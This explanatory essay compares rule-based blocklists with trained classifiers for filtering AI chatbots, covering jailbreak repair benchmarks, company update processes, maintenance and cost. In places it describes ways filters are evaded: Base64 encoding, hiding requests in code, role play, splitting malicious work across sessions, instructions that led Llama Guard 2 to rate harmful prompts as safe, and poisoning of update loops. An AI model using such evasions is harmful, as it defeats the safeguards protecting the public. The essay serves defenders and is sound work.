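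Fine-tuning worked well only with the copies. When the guard model was trained on repeats of the observed jailbreaks, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded, counting original and altered attacks together. With 1,000 attempted copies per family, that fell to about 1.3%. The two training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the copies. Against the regular expressions, the copies only halved the attacks' success rate. Without any copies, the added reminder worked better than either fine-tuning or the regular expressions.

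The number of copies mattered more than the quality of the model that wrote them. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut attacks' success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though the improvement was uneven. The other repairs gained almost nothing from a stronger model.

All five repairs made the system refuse more ordinary WildChat prompts, though Peng and colleagues consider the increase acceptable. Fine-tuning raised refusals the least. But the harmless prompts used in fine-tuning also came from WildChat, and Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on that collection before, so fine-tuning may have done better partly because the test prompts resembled its training data. It might wrongly block more prompts from users who write about other subjects or in other styles.

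### Where a rule could still win

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rules in this test, and it saw only one attack at a time. A person who had read 20 attacks might have noticed a phrase that every version needed and blocked the whole family with one rule. Current models would probably also write better rules than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024. The experiment compares fine-tuning with one early method of automatic rule writing, and the gap might be smaller today.

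The other models in the test are just as old. The altered attacks were set in advance, and no one studied the repaired filter to find a way around it. The researchers warn that attackers who know how a developer repairs its filter might design attacks to exploit that repair method.

A rule is a good repair when the attack has to keep a recognisable form. Yang and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard model 100 harmful requests, and it blocked 72% of them, but only 12% when the same requests were in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A text pattern can catch long Base64 strings without decoding them. It would also block a programmer who pasted in an encoded file, so the rule makes more sense for a shop's chatbot than for a coding assistant. When the researchers hid the requests in computer code, the model blocked 20%. A pattern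 would be less useful there because ordinary programmers often paste in code.

Another advantage of rules is that a regular expression cannot follow instructions in the text it is checking. A guard model that is itself a language model may follow them, and while building the benchmark, Peng and colleagues used such instructions to get Llama Guard 2 to rate harmful prompts as safe.

### How Anthropic finds and repairs jailbreaks

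Both repairs depend on someone noticing the attack. RapidResponseBench assumes the developer can recognise a harmful answer only after the user has received it, for example because a careful check takes too long to run while the user waits. An attack keeps working until the developer finds it and finishes the repair.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how the company looks for new attacks on models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Classifiers too slow to use during a conversation examine the traffic afterwards. Outside firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Anthropic also pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks.

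Anthropic tested Peng and colleagues' method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break its classifiers. It split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on copies of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than the benchmark because people wrote the later attacks by hand, without knowing how they would be used. But they were trying to beat the old classifier, and some were probably continuing with ideas from the first half, so the result doesn't show how well the new classifier would withstand people who could test attacks against it.

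The repair also raised the share of GPQA biology questions that were wrongly blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks that adding harmless questions about advanced biology to the training data could reverse the increase.

Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to create the new classifier and another one to two hours to evaluate it. Deploying it could add days. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers to fix a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days, close to the six days EasyList's editors took on average to deal with a missed ad. Attacks that expose a more basic weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks or months.

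Replacing the classifier with a rule would save little training time. Staff would still have to test the rule on harmless prompts, but a new entry in a list can take effect within minutes, while a new model may take days. A company could therefore block the known wording at once and remove the rule when the retrained classifier is ready. Anthropic lists filtering by regular expressions among the layers it might add if public jailbreaks became too common.

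### Harm that happens before the repair

Peng and colleagues argue that rapid repair suits harms that build up slowly. A developer can fix a jailbreak that makes a chatbot swear after the first few complaints, but the repair comes too late if one answer can cause serious damage.

Anthropic's plan assumes that most of the danger is of the slower kind. According to its analysis, a person with only basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, and a jailbreak that stopped working after a few days would leave them without help. Anthropic expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. A filter with that record could seriously disrupt a project that needs months of advice, though it would do poorly if it had to stop every harmful answer.

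The weak point is the assumption about time. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might quickly get a useful plan and carry it out without further help. It says it can't be confident how likely this is, and that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. Someone could also find a jailbreak and keep it secret, but Anthropic considers this unlikely to work for long because many other people are looking for jailbreaks and have reasons to report or publish them.

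Most bypasses reveal much less than a universal jailbreak would. In a public challenge, 339 people got past Anthropic's classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight, and each of them spent an estimated 33 hours or more. A developer therefore has to decide which reports deserve an urgent repair, especially if the repair will block more harmless requests.

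Anthropic drafted a severity scale for Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filters in 2026 to help with this decision. Each jailbreak is scored on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone could discover the jailbreak. The four scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

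The scores depend on what attackers can already do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score 0 now that every security scanner detects it. Anthropic may also raise a score if it has no quick way to stop the attack. In the meantime, it can enlarge the safety margin around its classifiers.

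### Automatic retraining at Sangfor

The Chinese technology company Sangfor updates a commercial filter mainly by retraining it. Its system, described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, needs more evidence than RapidResponseBench did. Staff first confirm that the filter has a gap and collect at least 30 examples. Programs then write about 4,000 training examples and retrain the filter. The new version can go into service if its F1 score reaches 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier threat.

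A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026 the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The other was an attack in a language with little training text. The system failed on it twice because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages, and staff had to take over.

Some of the gaps involved wrongful blocks as well as missed attacks. These are the results for two of the threats, measured mostly on real customer traffic:

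| Threat | Harmful prompts caught before | Harmful prompts caught after | Harmless prompts blocked before | Harmless prompts blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | 43% | 99% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Harmful requests presented as role play | 97% | 98% | 67% | 1.7% |

The original filter caught almost all the harmful role play, but it also blocked two thirds of the harmless role play. Another blocking rule could only have made this overblocking worse, and an exception for role play would have let the attacks through. After retraining, the filter could distinguish harmful role play from harmless. Both sets of test prompts resemble the threat in question, so the last column doesn't show how often the filter blocks ordinary traffic.

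The updates also worked on attacks that Sangfor had not collected. The researchers recreated three published attacks of the same types as the new jailbreaks, and the final version of the filter had F1 scores of 92% to 97% on them. As in the other experiments, no one adapted the attacks to the updated filter.

Finding the gap was again a separate problem. The novelty detector from Yang and colleagues never flagged some harmful content, such as misinformation about territorial disputes, because it looked like ordinary text. Their guard model therefore did not adapt, and its F1 score stayed at 19%. Sangfor learns of most such gaps from its customers. It also measures how far each conversation is from the training data, and staff review any group of at least 30 unusual ones. Staff also read research papers and security forums to find new jailbreak techniques. *GuardrailAgent* automates part of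 that search by having a model look for new papers on jailbreaks and store those that describe a major attack.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can corrupt this kind of update loop by planting examples. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat, partly to make that harder. It also trains every version from the original base model, so staff can discard a bad update completely and return to the previous version.

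### Repairing a written description

Uber's filter for its customer-facing AI agents combines features of both repairs. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) explains that each agent has a list of the kinds of request it should handle and another of the kinds it should refuse. A model interprets the entries, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard does with its policies, so Uber can respond to a new attack by revising the list of requests to refuse. If the filter would block a legitimate request, Uber can add that kind of request to the list of those to handle.

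If the two lists overlap, the model gets conflicting instructions, so Uber's system looks for overlaps and resolves them.

In a test covering attacks, off-topic requests and legitimate ones, the filter made the right decision 95.9% of the time, compared with 85.7% for a general language model used as a filter. It wrongly approved 4.7% of prompts and answers, compared with 25.0% for the general model. Much of the gain came from off-topic requests, of which the filter detected 93.5% and the general model 57.3%. These figures don't measure how well a new entry stops a new attack.

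Uber's approach also depends on each agent having a narrow job. An assistant that books rides can refuse a chemistry question without working out whether it is dangerous, but a general chatbot has to answer chemistry questions every day.

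## What does each kind of filter cost to maintain?

A blocklist needs people to keep writing, correcting and deleting rules. A classifier needs less writing but more testing, because its error rates can change even when nobody has modified it, and retraining can undo earlier fixes. It also uses far more computing power for each check. Both depend on someone noticing the harmful outputs that get through, and a delay in noticing them can matter more than which filter is used.

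| Work | Blocklist | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing misses | Users report them, and editors monitor some sources | Developers search their traffic, pay testers and follow public forums |
| Making the repair | Someone writes a rule, often within minutes | Staff confirm and label examples, then retrain the model |
| Testing for wrongful blocks | Editors check what the new rule matches | Developers retest the whole filter |
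| Removing what is obsolete | Editors delete old rules and exceptions | Developers reset thresholds and review old training data |
| Running cost | Negligible | Milliseconds to seconds of computing per check |
| Handling complaints | Editors can find and change the line responsible | Developers collect similar cases, then retrain or move the threshold |
| Dependence on others | Often a few editors | Often one supplier |

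The human work involved is hard to compare. EasyList and its sister lists received about 105 edits a day in the year to April 2024, while Sangfor's staff spent about two hours on each of roughly five new threats a month. But those two hours don't include finding the gap, and EasyList's maintainers have to cover the whole web.

An AI company also has a harder time than an ad blocker's maintainers noticing what its filter misses. People who see an unwanted ad may well report it, but a user who has tricked a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer has good reason not to.

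### Slow noticing and slow repairs

A simple model shows how these delays add up. It is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions rather than measurements:

harmful passes = attempts per day × (days to notice + days to fix + share of variants that escape the repair × days to the next repair)

Suppose attackers use a new jailbreak 200 times a day. Every attempt succeeds until the developer has noticed the attack and fixed the filter. After that, only the variants that escape the repair succeed, and they keep succeeding until the next repair 30 days later. A rule takes one day and lets 40% of variants escape, while a classifier update takes three days and lets 5% escape:

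| Repair | Days to notice | Calculation | Harmful passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 5 | 200 × (5 + 1 + 0.40 × 30) | 3,600 |
| Classifier update | 5 | 200 × (5 + 3 + 0.05 × 30) | 1,900 |
| Rule | 30 | 200 × (30 + 1 + 0.40 × 30) | 8,600 |
| Classifier update | 30 | 200 × (30 + 3 + 0.05 × 30) | 6,900 |

If it takes 5 days to notice the problem, the two repairs have the same total when about 12% of variants escape the rule. A rule might keep escapes that low against long encoded strings. If more escape, the classifier repair has the lower total. Even if the update took 10 days, the upper end of Anthropic's usual range, the total would be 3,300, still below the rule's 3,600.

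Using the rule as a stopgap until the classifier is ready results in the fewest successful attempts, 1,660 in total. All attempts succeed for the first six days, 40% for the next two, and 5% for the 30 days after that.

If a developer takes 30 days to notice an attack, 6,000 harmful outputs pass the filter in that time, whichever repair the developer then chooses. Halving that delay would prevent 3,000 of them, while cutting the classifier update from three days to one would prevent only 400 harmful outputs. The developer's next hire should therefore work on finding attacks.

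The model leaves out attackers' tendency to switch to whatever still works, which would probably make the share that escapes grow before the next repair. It also gives all harmful answers equal weight and does not count the harmless requests that each repair blocks.

### Upkeep that a classifier hides

Software engineers call shortcuts that save work now but create more work later "technical debt". Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the idea to trained models in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that developers can build a useful model quickly but commonly face "massive ongoing maintenance costs" afterwards.

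Several of the problems that make machine learning systems hard to maintain also apply to learned filters. One is entanglement. A model weighs all its inputs together, so a change meant to fix one kind of decision can alter others. Another is the hidden feedback loop, in which a model's decisions influence the data it later learns from, as happens in self-training. A third is undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use a model's output without the developers' knowledge. For example, if another team starts using a filter's scores to suspend accounts, a change to the scores that looks harmless could get the wrong people suspended.

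Blocklists also build up technical debt, such as EasyList's unused rules and the old exceptions that advertisers abused. An editor can at least read those line by line, whereas a classifier's debt shows up only if someone runs the right tests.

A fixed threshold is a common example, and Packt Hub includes it in a summary of the Google paper. A threshold keeps wrongful blocks below a limit only while harmless items keep getting similar scores. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* measured what happens when they don't. The researcher trained a malware detector on three months of files, with a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless ones. One copy then stayed unchanged, while the researcher retrained another every month:

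| Month | Harmless files flagged, unchanged | Harmless files flagged, retrained | Malware caught, unchanged | Malware caught, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| January 2020 | 0.35% | 0.34% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| February 2020 | 0.62% | 0.03% | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| July 2020 | 0.06% | 0.19% | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| September 2020 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 96.2% | 99.5% |

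In February the unchanged detector flagged six times as many harmless files as planned. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million harmless items a day would wrongly block 62,000 of them instead of 10,000. The detector's AUROC never fell below 0.9986, so a developer who monitored only that measure would have missed the increase.

Monthly retraining mostly kept the false-positive rate down, but it didn't lower the rate in January, and in February it also reduced the share of malware caught. By July the unchanged detector's false-positive rate had returned to normal, and the main benefit of retraining was catching more malware.

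The researcher recommends monitoring how often the threshold raises an alert. This takes little effort, but a rise could mean either more mistakes or more attacks. Pal and colleagues likewise treat changes in Uber's block rate as a reason to investigate, since only labeled examples can show whether the blocks were wrong.

Harmless items change for ordinary reasons. *DRIFT* (Lee, Jung and Jeong, 2026) studies detectors for the machine-generated domain names that some malware uses to contact its operators. It cites earlier research in which about a third of the million most popular domains changed within a year. The paper's detector wrongly flagged hexieshaanxi, a legitimate Chinese name, because its letter combinations were unfamiliar to a model trained mostly on English.

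In tests of three existing detectors on data from 2017 to 2025, training on recent data helped, but the improvement faded within a year or two. To retrain successfully, a team has to notice promptly that the data has changed, label the new items correctly, and start from a sound model.

A threshold can even be wrong on the first day a filter is used. *Beyond AUROC* set thresholds for several jailbreak detectors using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. On prompts from real chatbot users, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on which language model it was protecting. Resetting the threshold with real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but the detectors then generally caught fewer attacks. For a simple probe on Meta's Llama 2, average detection fell from 95% to 71%. A company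 that tests a filter only on curated prompts can therefore overestimate both how accurate it is and how many attacks it will catch.

### Updates that undo earlier repairs

Retraining can also make a classifier miss attacks it used to catch. Suppose a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 known attacks. After retraining, it catches 60 it had missed but misses 40 it had caught. Its catch rate rises from 90% to 92%, yet 40 old attacks work again. Attackers can find them by retrying their old attacks.

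Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, use the term "security regression" for when an updated detector misses malware it used to catch. In their tests, detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware samples they had caught before an update. This could happen even when average performance improved. The detectors learned from new data with little or no access to the old data, so a company that retrains on both may see less regression. Training that penalised changes to correct decisions cut the regression by up to half.

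*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an update may also start blocking harmless items that the previous version correctly allowed. A user whose request used to work will probably find this more annoying than a mistake that was always there.

Repairing a detector to catch one family of attacks can make it worse at catching others, and sometimes that family too. *Beyond AUROC* tests a detector that compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, half of them malicious. On Llama 3, replacing 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling a single family of attacks raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%. Average detection of the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%, which a developer might accept. On a model from Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the other families from 47% to about 10%, and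 of the intended family from 44% to 32%.

A new blocking rule cannot cause this kind of damage, because the other rules still match what they matched before. Adding an exception or deleting a rule can let old attacks back in, but an editor can see which line caused the problem. Ghiani and colleagues note that antivirus products often combine trained models with signatures, fixed patterns for known malware. Signatures keep catching the same files after every update, but miss slightly modified ones.

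Developers who rely on a classifier need to keep a collection of old attacks and harmless requests and run every new version against it. Average scores are not enough. Sangfor's release test, for instance, allows the F1 score on an earlier threat to fall by up to five points, so some attacks that the filter used to stop could get through again.

### What a careful update involves

Uber chose a model that reads written descriptions partly because it is easier to update, since staff mostly maintain text. Pal and colleagues also tried a classifier fine-tuned on examples from particular agents. It worked well for those agents but less well for new ones, or when an agent's job changed, so it would have needed periodic retraining. Comparing each request with stored examples was the fastest method, but someone would have had to maintain a collection of examples for every agent.

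Changes to an agent's description still need testing. Uber's staff edit a copy and run it on three sets of examples, one of clear cases, one of attacks and borderline cases, and one of samples from real traffic. They leave out the examples that prompted the change, since a description written to fix certain mistakes will do well on them. The new version then runs in shadow mode before it starts blocking in a limited share of traffic. A person has to approve every version that goes live, and staff can restore the previous one if something goes wrong.

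The researchers studied the filter's mistakes and clarified its description of allowed requests. This single round of rewording raised detection of off-topic requests from 83% to 94% without increasing wrongful blocks. Adding a list of forbidden requests didn't help overall, because it caught only a few more bad requests and raised wrongful blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%. Adding text to a policy can therefore make a filter worse, just as adding rules can make a blocklist worse.

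Pal and colleagues report wrongful blocks below 1% and wrongful passes below 2% in production across various agents, which are good results for narrow assistants.

Developers can also save work by retraining only when they detect a change. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) compared this approach with retraining at every interval. Retraining only after a detected change required about 40% fewer new models and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on average. The saving depends on detecting changes reliably, because a missed change would leave the old model in place for longer.

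### Computing costs

Blocklists take almost no computing time to run. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simple rules checked each event in a simulated company network in about a microsecond, while a language model took 0.9 to 6 seconds to judge an alert.

Checks that take little computation can still create a lot of work for people. A more elaborate set of rules in the same study detected 69% of attacks but raised 4,310 false alarms a day. Adding exceptions for particular users and machines cut false alarms to 62 a day and lowered detection to 60%. Any company that sends matches to human reviewers needs that kind of tuning. The tuned rules detected only 22% of attacks of the types the researcher added later, so people would have to keep writing new rules.

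*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) timed six filters for language models. Its table gives the results in seconds, but its text gives the same numbers in milliseconds. Seconds must be right. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 takes over 57 milliseconds per prompt on a high-end chip. Xin and colleagues' figure of 0.028 for Llama Guard is plausible in seconds, but in milliseconds it would be about 2,000 times faster than that. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers and is reached over the internet, also could not have judged an exchange in 7 milliseconds.

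With the units corrected, filters differ enormously in speed:

| Filter | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier | 0.009 seconds | *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* |
| Uber's filter | 0.019–0.025 seconds | Pal and colleagues |
| Llama Guard | 0.028 seconds | Xin and colleagues |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.455 seconds | Xin and colleagues |
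| o3 | 7.22 seconds | Xin and colleagues |
| GradSafe, which analyses a model's internal response to a prompt | 40.67 seconds | Xin and colleagues |

The researchers used different equipment and texts, so only the large differences are meaningful. For filters that check both the prompt and the answer, the times from Xin and colleagues cover both checks. Uber's filter is fast partly because it writes only one token, to allow or block. About 93% of its input is the same instructions every time, and the system stores the result of processing them.

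Xin and colleagues conclude that most filters add little delay. That holds for Llama Guard, but a 7-second delay is long for a chatbot user, and 40 seconds is far too long. o3 would also cost far more than Llama Guard, at $0.0096 per exchange, or $96,000 a day for 10 million exchanges. It let fewer jailbreaks through than Llama Guard, but it wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary, harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, compared with 6% for Llama Guard.

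Writing out reasoning accounts for much of the expense. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) tested a guard model that writes a case for a prompt being safe and a case for it being unsafe before classifying it. On one chip, it handled 1.5 prompts a second, compared with 15 for a guard model that classifies prompts without writing out its reasoning. A service using the slower model would need ten times as many chips to handle the same traffic.

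Delay matters less when the main task is slow. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that checks the actions of an AI agent. A typical task needs about four checks of about 0.6 seconds each, which together make up only 7% of the time the task takes.

The cheapest learned filters reuse computation from the model they protect. *PGuard* (2026) found that running a second large guard model could raise the cost of serving a chatbot to 2.7 times the original, while a guard built into the chatbot's own model added 3.6% for text. Anthropic's roughly 40-fold saving from checking activations first is consistent with this. But a guard that reuses the model's computation probably needs retraining whenever the model changes.

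### When a supplier closes the service

Many companies avoid this work by using someone else's classifier, but they then depend on the supplier to keep it running and to tell them when it changes. One example of the risk is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Since 2017 it has scored comments for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

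Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that Perspective will stop after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, and that it will not help customers move to another one. Discourse, which makes forum software, has been contacting customers who use Perspective. In a discussion on its site, *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users suggested switching to general language models, but one forum owner said they had no other tool for detecting toxic posts.

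Each customer that replaces Perspective has to connect a different service, then choose new thresholds and test them on its own comments, because a score of 0.8 from another classifier may mean something quite different.

Even while the service was running, Jigsaw retrained the model without giving customers a way to stay on an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) notes that Perspective's maintainers had warned that scores might change unannounced. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers resubmitting an old collection of prompts. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores may well have been better, since insults and coded language change. But a website with a fixed threshold could have started blocking much less without anyone changing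 a setting.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, an undocumented limit. A filter that relied on Perspective could have missed abuse later in a long comment.

A public blocklist is easier for new maintainers to take over. EasyList depends on a handful of editors, but when its founder died in 2009, other volunteers could continue the work because they had all the rules. If everyone stopped editing it, existing copies would keep blocking but gradually miss more. A company that has downloaded a guard model, such as Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard, can also keep using it, since the supplier can't withdraw that copy or change its scores, but the company has to do its own retraining.

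## How far does the tracker experience carry over to AI filters?

Tracker blocking is a good guide to how opponents evade a filter, but less so to how anyone detects the evasion and what they can do about it. Most of the differences between the two problems arise because people who install an ad blocker want it to work, whereas some of an AI company's own users are trying to defeat its filter.

### Cheap disguises and harder acts

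Trackers and jailbreaks are both easy to disguise. A tracking company can register a new domain, and a chatbot user can reword a prompt. Language models have made this even easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until none did. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could now get round new detections faster than defenders can write them.

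An advertiser could automate the creation of new domains and page labels in the same way, so the problem applies to any blocklist. A classifier would also become less effective if an attacker could test against it freely. WebGraph lost about half of its correct blocks when a simulated tracker could query it without limit.

Trackers and jailbreaks often depend on an underlying act that is harder to change than their appearance. A tracker has to recognise a person again, so WebGraph follows stored identifiers. A jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer, so active monitoring checks for one. But some attackers don't need any single answer that looks harmful. One Iranian user in Anthropic's report split the work of building malware and phishing pages into ordinary web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when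 the tasks came in small pieces over several sessions. Trackers can also split their work between scripts. AdGraph connects the events on a page, and an AI company can similarly connect a user's conversations.

Even a complete record of a user's conversations may not show whether the work is dangerous. Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to redesign toxins for a national programme, mostly presenting the work as medical research. Anthropic's biology classifier allowed most of this because the company had built it to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields. Tracking is easier to define, and Privacy Badger can block a domain for following people across three sites, regardless of why its owner wants the data.

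Wrongful blocks can drive people away from both ad blockers and AI filters. People can usually switch off an ad blocker on a site it breaks, but they may have to change chatbots to get away from an AI filter. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Claude Fable 5 users might see more false positives as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats. Strict filters also send attackers elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, and its staff turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker.

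### Blocking people instead of answers

A browser has to fetch a tracker from some address, so one rule can often block it on every site. A model writes each harmful answer afresh, so there is no address to block, and two answers with the same dangerous content may have few words in common. This difference strongly favours classifiers for judging text.

A user's account is something like a tracker's address. When a company bans an account, it adds an entry to a blocklist of people instead of content. The list is easy to enforce and requires no judgement about chemistry or computer code, but it fails when someone returns under another name.

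In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays that hid their location. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

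Recognising a returning user can be difficult even when the danger is more immediate. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports one lawsuit's claim that OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months before its user carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI closed the account, but the user opened another. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had a system for detecting returning users but discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

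Companies therefore also link accounts by what their users do. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company banned for producing covert propaganda. Their users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location with VPNs, and one group asked for posts that would appear to come from Americans. Investigators also found the resulting text and images on X, posted by accounts that appeared to be fake. Many honest people use a VPN or write in Chinese, so a rule based on either sign alone would ban too many of them. OpenAI had to weigh the signs together, and it decided that some images matching an earlier operation were not enough to prove a connection.

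To link conversations, a company has to record what people do over time, much as a tracker does. Some business customers pay for services that store no conversations, and the chikungunya platform used one of these to hide its content.

Large operations also spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI company Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, so a per-account limit would not have caught them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts and act against all of them together, which is like blocking a tracking company instead of one of its domains.

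AI companies have an advantage over EasyList's editors because they decide who gets an account, while the editors can't stop an advertiser from registering another domain. Anthropic can require proof of identity when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans accounts whose holders don't provide it. Stolen payment cards and resellers make this less effective. One account Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so an AI company may not know how many people are using an account or who they are.

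Filters can also make exceptions for approved people. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to models with more permissive biology filters. This helps when a harmless request differs from a harmful one only in who makes it. But like EasyList's old exception for a lapsed domain, an approval becomes a risk if someone else takes over the account. Criminals described in Anthropic's report used one stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks while attacking other organisations.

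Lists are thus more useful for blocking people than for blocking answers, provided that classifiers and investigators keep finding new entries. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they show that bans can fail but not how often.

### Sharing what one company has found

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that an attacker may use several AI models for different parts of one operation. When that happens, no single company can see the whole operation, but a tip from another company can fill some of the gaps. For example, OpenAI's investigation of a group in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

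Companies publish some indicators of misuse in a form similar to a tracker list. In April 2026, Anthropic found a network of dating apps that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people. It published the operation's domain names, an IP address and the app names. Network administrators can block those domains as an ad blocker would, but the entries wouldn't help another AI company recognise the conversations, which looked like ordinary role play.

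Companies share jailbreaks more privately. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about threats and weaknesses. The six participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). They may use what they receive only for safety and security. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, they have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to share information about competitors copying their models.

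Keeping this exchange confidential prevents attackers from studying it the way some advertisers study EasyList's changes. But outsiders can't correct mistakes, and smaller developers can't use the collections unless the Forum admits them. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies.

Sharing helps lists and classifiers about equally. A company can add another company's text pattern to its list immediately. Retraining a classifier on a shared jailbreak takes longer but stops more variants. The agreement allows members to generate training examples from what they receive.

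### Who reports a miss?

EasyList's users mostly report missed ads and often overlook wrongful blocks. Users of AI filters probably do the reverse, since they notice a refusal but keep quiet about a forbidden answer they wanted. A company that relied on complaints would therefore keep loosening its filter.

People have good reason to report some kinds of harm, such as an answer that encouraged them to hurt themselves or a web page whose hidden instructions took control of their AI agent.

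Companies pay people to find jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The programme is private, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. A separate public programme, opened in March, excludes jailbreaks but accepts reports of ways to evade account bans and of prompt injections that take control of a user's agent at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). Ordinary security flaws can earn much more, up to $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026).

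Anthropic accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws. In June 2026, Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Developers can also invite attacks before a filter goes into service. For example, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). People also look for weaknesses in independent contests, such as one with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

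Bounties only partly replace the reports of millions of annoyed web users. Testers look for whatever earns a reward, which may be a universal jailbreak even when criminals are using a narrow one. The lack of reports moderately favours classifiers over rule lists, because a classifier may still catch an unnoticed attack if it resembles older ones.

### What one miss can cost

A missed tracker adds a little to what a company knows about someone. A missed answer about weapons could contribute to many deaths. A simple formula shows how this should affect a filter. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful item through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

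p > B / (B + M)

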